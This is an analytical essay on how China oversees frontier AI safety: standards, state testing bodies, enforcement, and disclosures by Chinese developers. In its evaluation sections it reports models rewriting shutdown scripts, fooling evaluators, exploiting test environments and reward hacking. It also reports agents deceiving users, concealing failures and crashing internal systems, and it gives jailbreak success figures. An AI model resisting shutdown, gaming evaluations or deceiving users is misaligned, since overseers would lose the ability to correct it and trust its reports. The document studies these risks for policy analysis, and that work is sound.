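Loss of control isn't on the list. The second risk is a dangerous capability, but Chen described it as a threat from American models to Chinese infrastructure, not as something Chinese developers should test for in their own models. His ministry's job is to deal with foreign threats, so the list shouldn't be read as the government's overall ranking. Even so, a minister writing at length about AI safety in September 2026 left out loss of control, which TC260 included in its preface the next day.

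Chinese officials also use the framework to answer foreigners. On 15 September, reporters asked the foreign ministry about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and mentioned that China had released version 3.0 the day before. Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0, which also came with an English translation, was for show, and concluded that it was mainly for a domestic audience. They pointed out that TC260 had released it during the domestic cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN meetings a week later, and that the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards.

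Guo's remarks leave companies free to talk about loss of control, but Chinese state media have criticized calls for slower development. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other American executives made such a call in September, a China Daily editorial described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as CNA reports, and the Global Times compared it to the Cold War. A Chinese developer could quote TC260 on deceptive models without much risk, but it might be more nervous about announcing the conditions under which it would stop training. The claim that company plans are presumptuous is therefore more convincing for promises to pause than for tests, and a company could publish its tests without promising to pause.

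### What officials mean by loss of control

Analysts, including specialists in DigiChina's forum, have good reason to question whether Chinese officials mean the same thing by "loss of control" as AI safety researchers do. CNA writes that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. OhmyNews argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society.

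Chinese officials can mean different things by "loss of control". In the English text of version 2.0, TC260 used it for the spread of weapons knowledge to terrorists, which doesn't involve an AI disobeying anyone. In the agent guidelines, it can cover an ordinary malfunction. A Party official might consider an AI out of control if it spreads forbidden political ideas, even if it is doing exactly what its user asked. How often officials use the phrase is therefore a poor measure of their concern about misalignment.

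Some people in and around the CAC clearly mean misalignment when they warn about loss of control, judging by the behaviour they describe. Version 3.0 describes models that rewrite shutdown scripts and fool evaluators, which is very hard to read as a political concern. Wang's warning about sandboxes is also hard to read that way. Xi's phrase about human control is too general to show whether he means misalignment too.

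They may also understand the danger and still give it a low priority. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority accepted that it could happen. It made that judgement before the July attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed some minds. OpenAI eventually contained its agents, so the attack was not a full loss of control, but it made the early stages of one seem more plausible.

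Loss of control is also only one of many risks that officials have to consider. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty, and Sheehan and Singer noted that control over political content had been the main driver of binding AI rules. Version 3.0 even lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng as saying that the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks identified as innovation proceeds. Under that approach, a danger that officials consider distant will get little attention until it becomes more immediate.

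The mandatory standard on agents will show officials' priorities better than another speech would. Requiring tests for deception or sandbox escape would make TC260's most worrying warnings binding on developers. If the standard requires only identities, permissions and a stop button, developers will still decide for themselves whether to look for misalignment.

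## Who tests frontier models, who enforces, and what the tests show

If the new standard on agents requires tests for deception or sandbox escape, somebody will have to run those tests or check the companies' results. Developers have their own evaluators for this, who can examine a model during training, switch off its safeguards and read the logs when it behaves oddly. These evaluators also work for the people who decide whether to release the model. A state body could replace them only if it had similar access, staff who knew how to use it, and the authority to delay a launch.

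### Testing through the filing system

The CAC can block a service from launching if it fails the filing tests. But none of the 31 risks in the filing standard is about hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. An official with one of the unfiltered test accounts could still ask a model to write attack software, but to learn how far the model could get in a real attack, the official would have to build a network for it to break into, give it hacking tools, let it work for hours and study what it had done. The filing procedure doesn't require this kind of test.

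A company can hire an outside assessor to prepare its filing report, but the assessor applies the same standard. The Straits Times reports that, under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would also test open models. Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed. Such a monitor could watch a model during training, when misalignment first appears, whereas a hired assessor sees only what the company provides.

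CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, became involved with AI agents after an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. According to Concordia AI, CNCERT warned users in mid-March about malicious plugins, known security flaws, web pages with hidden instructions that could trick the agent into leaking data, and cases where the agent misunderstood its user. It has since issued separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. The response was quick and useful, but it mostly concerned attacks on agents and didn't measure how well the underlying models could carry out attacks.

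### CAICT and the July benchmark

Among the government bodies, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, is the best candidate for testing frontier models. In February 2026 it published AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which updates the tests it launched in 2024. The original tests covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new version adds tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance, and a frontier safety category that includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous domains. Most of these topics would be familiar to an evaluator at an American company.

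CAICT has announced much more than it has tested. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than it originally planned. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

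CAICT's access also depends largely on the companies. According to ChinAI's description of the 2026 round, developers choose whether to register a model, so a developer could leave out one that was alarmingly good at hacking. CAICT can download an open-weight model without permission, but by then everyone else can too. It has usually published its results without naming the models, which probably makes companies more willing to take part but means customers can't use the results to avoid the worst performers.

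A different body under the ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, is developing the benchmark reported in the news in July 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and was recruiting companies and experts to help build a new one. The new benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The method combines human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures.

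The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard. This suggests that the centre wants a better way to measure risks that companies already have to test for. Better tests of jailbreak resistance would still be valuable, because criminals often reach dangerous capabilities through jailbreaks. But none of the six dimensions measures what the model could then do for the criminal. "Value alignment" might include some forms of misalignment, though in a Chinese standard it could just as easily mean agreement with official values.

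### The standards group and the safety association

Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260 writes standards but doesn't test models. Its four vice-chairs come from organisations with relevant technical staff: CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. If these organisations agreed on a method for testing dangerous capabilities, the group could turn it into a national standard fairly easily. At the group's first meeting, Zhou raised the possibility of countries recognising each other's evaluation results, for which China would need results that foreign governments trusted.

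Zhou's own organisation, Shanghai AI Lab, does test for these dangers. He co-wrote its latest risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which covers both attackers who exploit AI and systems that get out of control. The lab sets two kinds of threshold for each danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further. In an earlier round, the lab tested recent frontier models for dangers including deception, self-replication, and help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and found that none had crossed a red line.

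Shanghai AI Lab has also worked with two other Chinese institutions on PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test in which a model must move through several computers, some of them properly defended. Concordia AI reports that in 2025 seven frontier models could exploit some simple flaws, did much worse on larger networks, and never got past defences such as web application firewalls. Chinese models have since become much better at hacking. The test still shows that people close to the standards process know how to measure the skill, but they can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek act on the result.

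The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute. The British and American institutes test models for biological and hacking abilities, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up for such tests. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it also advises the government. It is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

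Several of its members do run tests, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some check for content that officials think damages China's image, while others resemble foreign tests of catastrophic risk, such as whether a model can advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They also say the government might prefer a coalition because it then doesn't have to choose one institution as the winner and can take part in international talks without imposing requirements on Chinese developers.

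State-linked researchers have tested for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, but their published tests appear to cover models that people could already use. Testing at that stage can warn users and inform work on the next model, but it comes too late to change what the developer does with the weights.

### Expertise and authority

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the planned talks between China and the United States, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The organisations that know most about testing models often lack the power to regulate them, and the agencies with that power lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. In China, the CAC, the ministries, the police, the security services and the army all have an interest in the subject, but no body has clear authority to evaluate frontier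 risks.

The American system has similar problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it does not license models or control their release, and companies work with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head four days after he started. In June the president signed an order that encourages developers, without requiring them, to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so it can run classified tests of the models' hacking abilities.

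This comparison weakens the idea that China is unusually careless, but it doesn't support the substitution view. When American officials can't evaluate a model, its developer generally does, and publishes some of that work. If a Chinese developer leaves evaluation to officials who can't do it either, the model may not be evaluated at all. The substitution view holds only if the Chinese state is considerably better at testing frontier models than the American one, and the Asia Society found that neither had the institutions it needed.

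Chinese scholars have made similar criticisms. According to Concordia AI, two law academics at Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They propose a permanent centre where industry, safety researchers and regulators would agree on methods and standards. The centre would classify models by capability and by how widely people could distribute them, an approach much closer to a company safety plan than the filing standard is.

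Zeng Yi directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing city government. Colville reports that on 30 September he wrote in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper for Party officials, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Zeng has expertise and a platform inside the political system, but it is not his job to decide what companies may release.

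### What officials have enforced

Chinese officials enforce AI rules more forcefully than most governments do, often without a formal penalty. They can refuse a filing number, order changes to a model or have an app store remove a product. In 2023, nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps were removed because they lacked licences, and nobody had to show that they were dangerous.

MiniMax's case is more relevant to frontier safety. According to Matt Sheehan, a CAC campaign made the company add safeguards against generating malicious code. This is evidence that the regulator will act on at least one dangerous capability even though no rule sets a limit on it. Developers therefore have reason to expect the regulator to intervene if their chatbots become popular tools for hackers. The case also counts against any version of the gap view in which officials care only about political content.

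But the campaign targeted AI applications, and the remedy was a product safeguard. A safety plan would also cover the underlying model, including its hacking ability, who inside the company may use it and whether its weights should be public. It is unclear whether officials measured the model's hacking ability before they intervened or only saw that it would produce malicious code on request. Checking whether it produces such code is much easier, and the CAC already has the staff and test accounts to do it.

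The legal basis for stopping a model before it reaches the public is less clear. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems that pose extreme risks. He wants strict conditions attached to prevent abuse. Concordia AI reports that he also considers the existing system poorly coordinated, weakly implemented and unclear about who has authority. In practice, the Party leadership could surely stop a project whenever it wanted. Zhou's proposal would matter when a mid-level official has a worrying test result and needs to know whether the law allows them to act on it.

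### Could the supervision be secret?

All of this evidence comes from public sources, and the Chinese state does not have to disclose how it supervises AI companies. The security ministries might be secretly testing frontier models for weapons knowledge and ordering changes. A regulator would have good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model attacks power stations would help other attackers.

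Some evidence suggests that information about dangers goes to officials instead of the public. Z.ai used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, and said that all of them were already public. According to Colville, the company has removed the list from its website and now says there that future findings will come out through state vulnerability databases. Colville also points to a well-documented decline in public information about emergencies under Xi Jinping. An outsider therefore can't treat a lack of public information about a test as good evidence that it didn't happen.

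Still, a testing programme can be publicly known even if its results are secret. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help spread nuclear weapons. The Asia Society describes who runs these tests, what they are for and how they led to a filter for nuclear questions whose design other developers can use. Only the details are classified. China may well be more secretive, but a programme covering every major developer would involve hundreds of people and be hard to hide completely.

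Indirect evidence could reveal undisclosed government testing. If companies regularly waited several weeks to release their strong models after finishing them, but didn't wait with their weaker ones, officials might be examining the strong ones. A single delay would be weak evidence, since companies also hold models back to fix faults or wait for computing power. Government spending could be more informative. A ministry that tested models for biological risks would need biologists, secure computers and contractors, and some of these would probably appear in job advertisements or procurement notices.

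Changes in the models' behavior could also be evidence of private instructions from officials. If models from four rival companies began refusing the same narrow set of questions about pathogens in the same month, with no new public standard, a private instruction would be a plausible explanation. Researchers could look for this pattern by giving the same questions to every version of each model. They could also compare a company's hosted service with its open weights, because an instruction that applied only to the service would leave the weights unchanged.

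Anyone who argues that secret supervision can replace a company's safety plan also has to show what that supervision achieves. If officials find that a model behaves dangerously and allow its release anyway, their testing has not replaced the plan. Published tests of released models therefore provide some evidence of the effects of supervision, even if the supervision itself is secret.

### CAICT's test of coding models

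In November 2025 CAICT published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It tested whether the models would write harmful code from a description, rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, or make mistakes in explaining code. Concordia AI gives the main figures. Non-experts who described what they wanted obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When the testers used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code maliciously.

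CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and called the risk from the remaining model controllable. These results are serious, although working code is far from enough for a successful attack on a defended company. The tests also measure the models' willingness to help more than the limits of their skill.

The results include evidence against both sides of the argument about state oversight. They show that a state body can test for a dangerous capability and publish unflattering findings about Chinese models, but also that models from three heavily regulated companies would often write attack code for an amateur. CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks in the accompanying report, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had previously spoken about their importance. According to the report, foreign evaluations tend to emphasise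 frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

The broadest comparison over time comes from Concordia AI, which is independent of the state. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers in China and abroad and tracks four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI runs standard tests and simulated attacks on the models, then gives each model a risk index for each danger. An index can rise because models have become more capable or because their safeguards haven't kept up.

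The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found record highs for all four dangers. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform* reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track only the riskiest model, so they don't mean that the average model's risk rose as much. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell on some measures, including cyberattacks.

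The main finding of Concordia AI's first-quarter 2026 report, released in May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July and announced in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the tests in the new version, so treating the 2025 and 2026 figures as one continuous series would be unwise. But the increase is large, and it fits the rapid improvement in frontier models' hacking skills.

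The split in the first quarter is roughly what one would expect if Chinese regulation influenced the models. Filing requires companies to train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some of that training could carry over to questions about weapons. No binding rule covers whether a model resists being shut down. However, the platform also covers American developers, which don't go through filing, so Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation. It may be easier to train a model to refuse harmful requests than to stop it cheating on legitimate tasks.

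### DeepSeek's outside assessment

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) examines one Chinese model in much more detail. It compares the model with its predecessor from April and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The testers used the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails, and had no access to its inner workings. DeepSeek commissioned the report but agreed the fee in advance, had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results, and could not veto the findings.

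The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in every area tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and it might help someone with laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was substantial, though other models did better on the hardest questions. It was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot.

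However, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. TC260 had described the same behaviour in its September framework.

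Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested. This may have made it behave better, or it may have treated the test as a game and behaved worse. The evaluators also noticed that the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem. They found few exact shortcuts of this kind but thought the tendency deserved continued attention. They had to read the evaluation logs to find it, and an official who looked only at a chatbot's answers would not have seen those logs.

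Overall, the model was substantially safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails it did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. But anyone who downloads the weights can run them without guardrails. If Chinese officials secretly tested this model for shutdown resistance, they either missed the problem or decided to tolerate it. The assessment also shows that people in Beijing already have many of the skills the state needs. They work for a private organisation that can advise DeepSeek but can't give it orders.

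Other outside tests have also found Chinese AI agents deceiving users, evading restrictions and concealing their failures, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express.

### What poor results can prove

Poor results on a dangerous-capability test are good evidence that state oversight is incomplete. If officials required every frontier model to resist adaptive jailbreaks and accept shutdown, and checked for both before release, a major developer's model should not fail such tests so often. Either the requirement doesn't exist, the passing score is very low, or nobody enforces it. Judging by the text of the Chinese rules, the first explanation is the most likely.

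The same results can't show that oversight is absent, because a model can pass every filing test and still write malware. Results for open weights are especially weak evidence about the CAC, because it reviews the public service. The difference between the two can be large, as in DeepSeek's shutdown test, where the figures were 40% and 12%.

Strict regulation elsewhere hasn't guaranteed good safety practices either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Mistral came last, even though the institute considers the European Union a leader in regulating AI safety. The grades measure how companies manage and disclose risks, not how their models perform in tests, and a failing grade doesn't show that a company's home region lacks AI law.

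It is also hard to say how Chinese models would behave without state oversight. They might write attack code even more readily than they do now, in which case the existing rules are helping despite the poor scores. Researchers could get some idea by testing models both on the dangers the filing standard covers, such as separatism and discrimination, and on those it leaves out. If the models did well on the first set and badly on the second, that would suggest oversight works but has a narrow scope. If they did badly on both, enforcement would be in doubt.

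## Whether the companies behave as the explanation predicts

Poor test results show that state oversight has not addressed some dangers, but they can't explain why the companies are so quiet. The companies' own conduct is better evidence for that. If company plans are redundant, developers would leave dangerous capabilities to officials. If plans are presumptuous, developers would wait for officials to name a danger and then follow the official position closely. Both claims fit the companies' conduct up to 2025 fairly well, but they fit the conduct in 2026 much less well.

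### DeepSeek's private tests

In September 2025, press reports said that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks. It did not publish the results. This fits the presumption claim, which predicts that a company will test for dangers it takes seriously but won't discuss them in public. The timing also fits, because TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework, which warns about weapons knowledge and loss of control, in the same month.

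The tests are harder to reconcile with the redundancy claim. Filing didn't require them, so DeepSeek was doing work that the state had not taken over. Officials may have asked for the tests privately, but then they were relying on the company's evaluators rather than replacing them. Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep such results private, including embarrassment.

### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

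The China AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, launched the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. They are the main example of Chinese companies making safety promises together. The signatories include Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot did not sign.

Each company promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, would test models before each release or update. The companies also promised to protect training data and users' data, secure the hardware and software that run their models, and research the safety of new applications such as agents. They promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks.

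The companies came closest to setting a red line when they promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they didn't say what the baselines would measure or what would happen if a model failed to meet one. For large models, they prioritized testing in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do all of this without checking whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

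Other parts of the text count against the political explanation. The companies promised to "proactively disclose" how they govern safety, and a body close to the industry ministry organised the promise, so the companies can hardly have thought that all publication would cause offence. The preamble also says that such commitments are key to earning the global community's trust.

CAICT then asked the signatories to provide details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged the companies to share their own methods for evaluating risks. If a state think tank was citing American companies' plans, a Chinese company's plan would not obviously have looked like it was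 usurping the state's role.

But the companies were to send these details to CAICT, which wanted to compile best practices for the industry. CAICT does not appear to have published the answers, and nothing compels signatories to keep their promise to disclose. SemiAnalysis's count suggests that the promise has had little effect. The episode therefore supports a modest version of the presumption claim, that companies will discuss their safety work with a state body that asks about it but tell the public much less.

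### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

Zhipu, or Z.ai, had made a more demanding promise seven months earlier. In May 2024 it and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework. Freshfields, an international law firm, explains that the framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

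Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Singer reports that the organisers had approached others, but that lack of interest may not have been why they didn't sign. MiniMax and a smaller developer, 01.AI, joined later.

Z.ai missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of company plans, still listed all three Chinese companies among the signatories without a framework. It is less clear whether Z.ai published one later. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. A month later the Future of Life Institute rated Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but press coverage of the institute's own 2025 index said that Z.ai had no public safety framework. In 2026 Z.ai told the institute that it was keeping its plan for controlling artificial general intelligence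 internal, though that plan might be separate from the framework it promised in Seoul.

Z.ai probably has not published a framework with the thresholds and stopping conditions it promised. The institute may have given the company credit for a less complete document.

Z.ai's signature still counts against both claims. A company that thought officials were already dealing with the subject would have had little reason to sign, and one afraid of pre-empting the Party would not have promised two foreign governments that it would publish its red lines. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration by then, so AI risk was not a forbidden subject, but no Chinese regulator had asked companies for thresholds. Z.ai doesn't seem to have suffered for signing. Two years later, officials consulted it and other companies about export controls.

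Z.ai's failure to publish is more ambiguous. The company may have reconsidered for political reasons, but METR's list of companies without a framework also included Mistral in France and Nvidia and Inflection in the United States, and Chinese politics can't have stopped them.

### Two models with hacking skills

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it completed safety evaluations and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

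Z.ai had good reason to be careful. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the company's figures. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Z.ai had partly created the danger itself. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks.

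Z.ai restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. The capability test, matching safeguards and delay amounted to a small part of a company safety plan, though a weak one. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it didn't expect the evaluations to change its decision about the release. Restricting features to trusted partners also achieves much less once anyone can download the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people used or modified the model. Still, it delayed the release of weights again with GLM 5.4, on similar grounds.

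Moonshot did nearly the opposite ten weeks later. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It kept the general coding data. According to The Indian Express, Moonshot also stated a general aim not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

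K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. If the score is a simple success rate, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often, on 19.0% of tasks instead of 9.5%. That would be a useful reduction in its hacking ability, but nobody independent has verified the figures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the precautions only slowed the growth of Kimi's hacking skills. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let others try to train the missing skills back in.

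Even with these weaknesses, Moonshot's announcement is hard to reconcile with the political explanation. No binding rule required the company to filter the data, compare the two versions or publish the scores, and it had not signed the 2024 commitments. It published a figure for how well a Chinese model can hack, which is the kind of information a company worried about state secrets should want to withhold.

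Moonshot's rule and the levels in DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks both depend on what other models can do. This is partly reasonable, because an open model that adds nothing to what criminals can already obtain does little extra harm. But the most capable models keep improving, and they include closed models whose owners can cut off an attacker's access. An open model with the same capabilities would be much harder to police. American companies have also weakened their plans by making exceptions for what competitors do.

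Whatever its weaknesses, DeepSeek's policy is a published company document about dangerous capabilities, so it counts against the substitution view, which was meant to explain why no such documents exist in China.

### Compliance at Alibaba and a new team at ByteDance

Alibaba provides the best evidence for the redundancy claim. In April 2025 it published a safety chapter in a joint report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a body under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* described the chapter as a rare example of transparency from a major Chinese developer. Alibaba described Moyu, a platform where its staff attack and defend models in simulated conditions, and RedChain, a tool that automatically generates attacks in several languages and over several rounds of conversation.

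Other parts of the system seem closer to the filing standard. Alibaba keeps a library of approved answers to common queries. If the library has no answer, the system screens both the user's question and the model's output for harmful or non-compliant content. Alibaba also selected some of its training data to suit Chinese regulations and culture. Concordia AI found that the company's practices mostly concerned compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. A company that equated safety with meeting the regulator's requirements would probably write a report like this one.

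Yet Alibaba's researchers write openly about misalignment. In January 2025, a team at its DAMO Academy published a method in which two strong models debate each other to help a weaker model supervise them. In June 2026, the Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, which means cheating to earn rewards in training. Colville gives the best-known example, in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets, and it scored more points than human players without finishing the race. The Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective" and that developers can't simply patch it.

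DeepSeek has been franker about actual incidents, including the model that reached GitHub and brought down internal systems. Colville reviewed technical papers from several Chinese labs and found reports of agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and of agents crashing internal infrastructure. No paper described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in a third party's systems.

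These papers show that a Chinese company can publicly discuss its own models' misbehaviour, but they don't commit the companies to anything. Explaining a training fault to other engineers is politically much safer than announcing when the company would stop training. Developers also have a commercial reason to study reward hacking, since few customers will pay for a coding model that fakes its test results.

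ByteDance has mostly made organisational changes. In August 2026 it reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating training data. This work may have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

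A separate team at Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, is more relevant. In October Seed announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers, mainly for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. They are to audit models at different stages of development, automate tests for security risks and prepare for future risks. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed also promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

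If ByteDance keeps that promise, the team will work on the stages that China's binding rules barely cover. The word "preparedness" comes from American companies, most obviously OpenAI, rather than from Chinese officials. The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported the team as a first for a Chinese frontier lab, and state media would be unlikely to give such coverage to a company that had overstepped. But ten researchers is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size, and Seed has so far announced jobs without announcing a policy.

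### Whether companies led or followed

The presumption claim is partly about order, so the dates matter:

| Date | Officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | Z.ai signs the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | TC260's first framework mentions loss of control | |
| December 2024 | CAICT announces the AI Safety Commitments | 17 companies sign them |
| April 2025 | Xi calls for early warning and emergency response systems for AI | Alibaba describes its safety practices eight days earlier |
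| September 2025 | TC260's second framework covers weapons knowledge | The press reports DeepSeek's private tests |
| May 2026 | Three agencies issue guidelines on agents | |
| June 2026 | Talks on AI export controls begin in private | Alibaba's Qwen team publishes its paper on reward hacking |
| July 2026 | Xi speaks publicly about loss of control of AI | |
| 14 August 2026 | | Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3 |
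| September 2026 | The CAC's Wang Lihong warns about sandbox escapes; TC260 releases version 3.0 | |
| October 2026, first half | | ByteDance's Seed announces its safety team |
| 16 October 2026 | Two ministries propose export controls | |
| 24 October 2026 | | Moonshot announces its cyber curbs |
| December 2026 | | DeepSeek publishes its policy on systemic risks |

Companies sometimes acted before the state did. Z.ai promised thresholds before TC260 had a framework. The Qwen paper appeared three months before TC260 added cheating on tests by models to its list of inherent risks. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 came more than two weeks before Wang's warning.

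A defender of the explanation could fairly reply that the 2026 disclosures are narrow and that most came after officials had made the subject safe to discuss. Z.ai's delay came a month after Xi's speech in Shanghai, which DigiChina identifies as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Some companies also knew more about the government's thinking than the public did. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the private talks began in June and involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) names the same three companies.

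The options in those talks ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Z.ai therefore had a strong reason to show that it could release open weights responsibly. DeepSeek may have had a similar reason. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* had reported that Beijing might sort open-weight models into tiers by risk, and DeepSeek's policy also uses levels.

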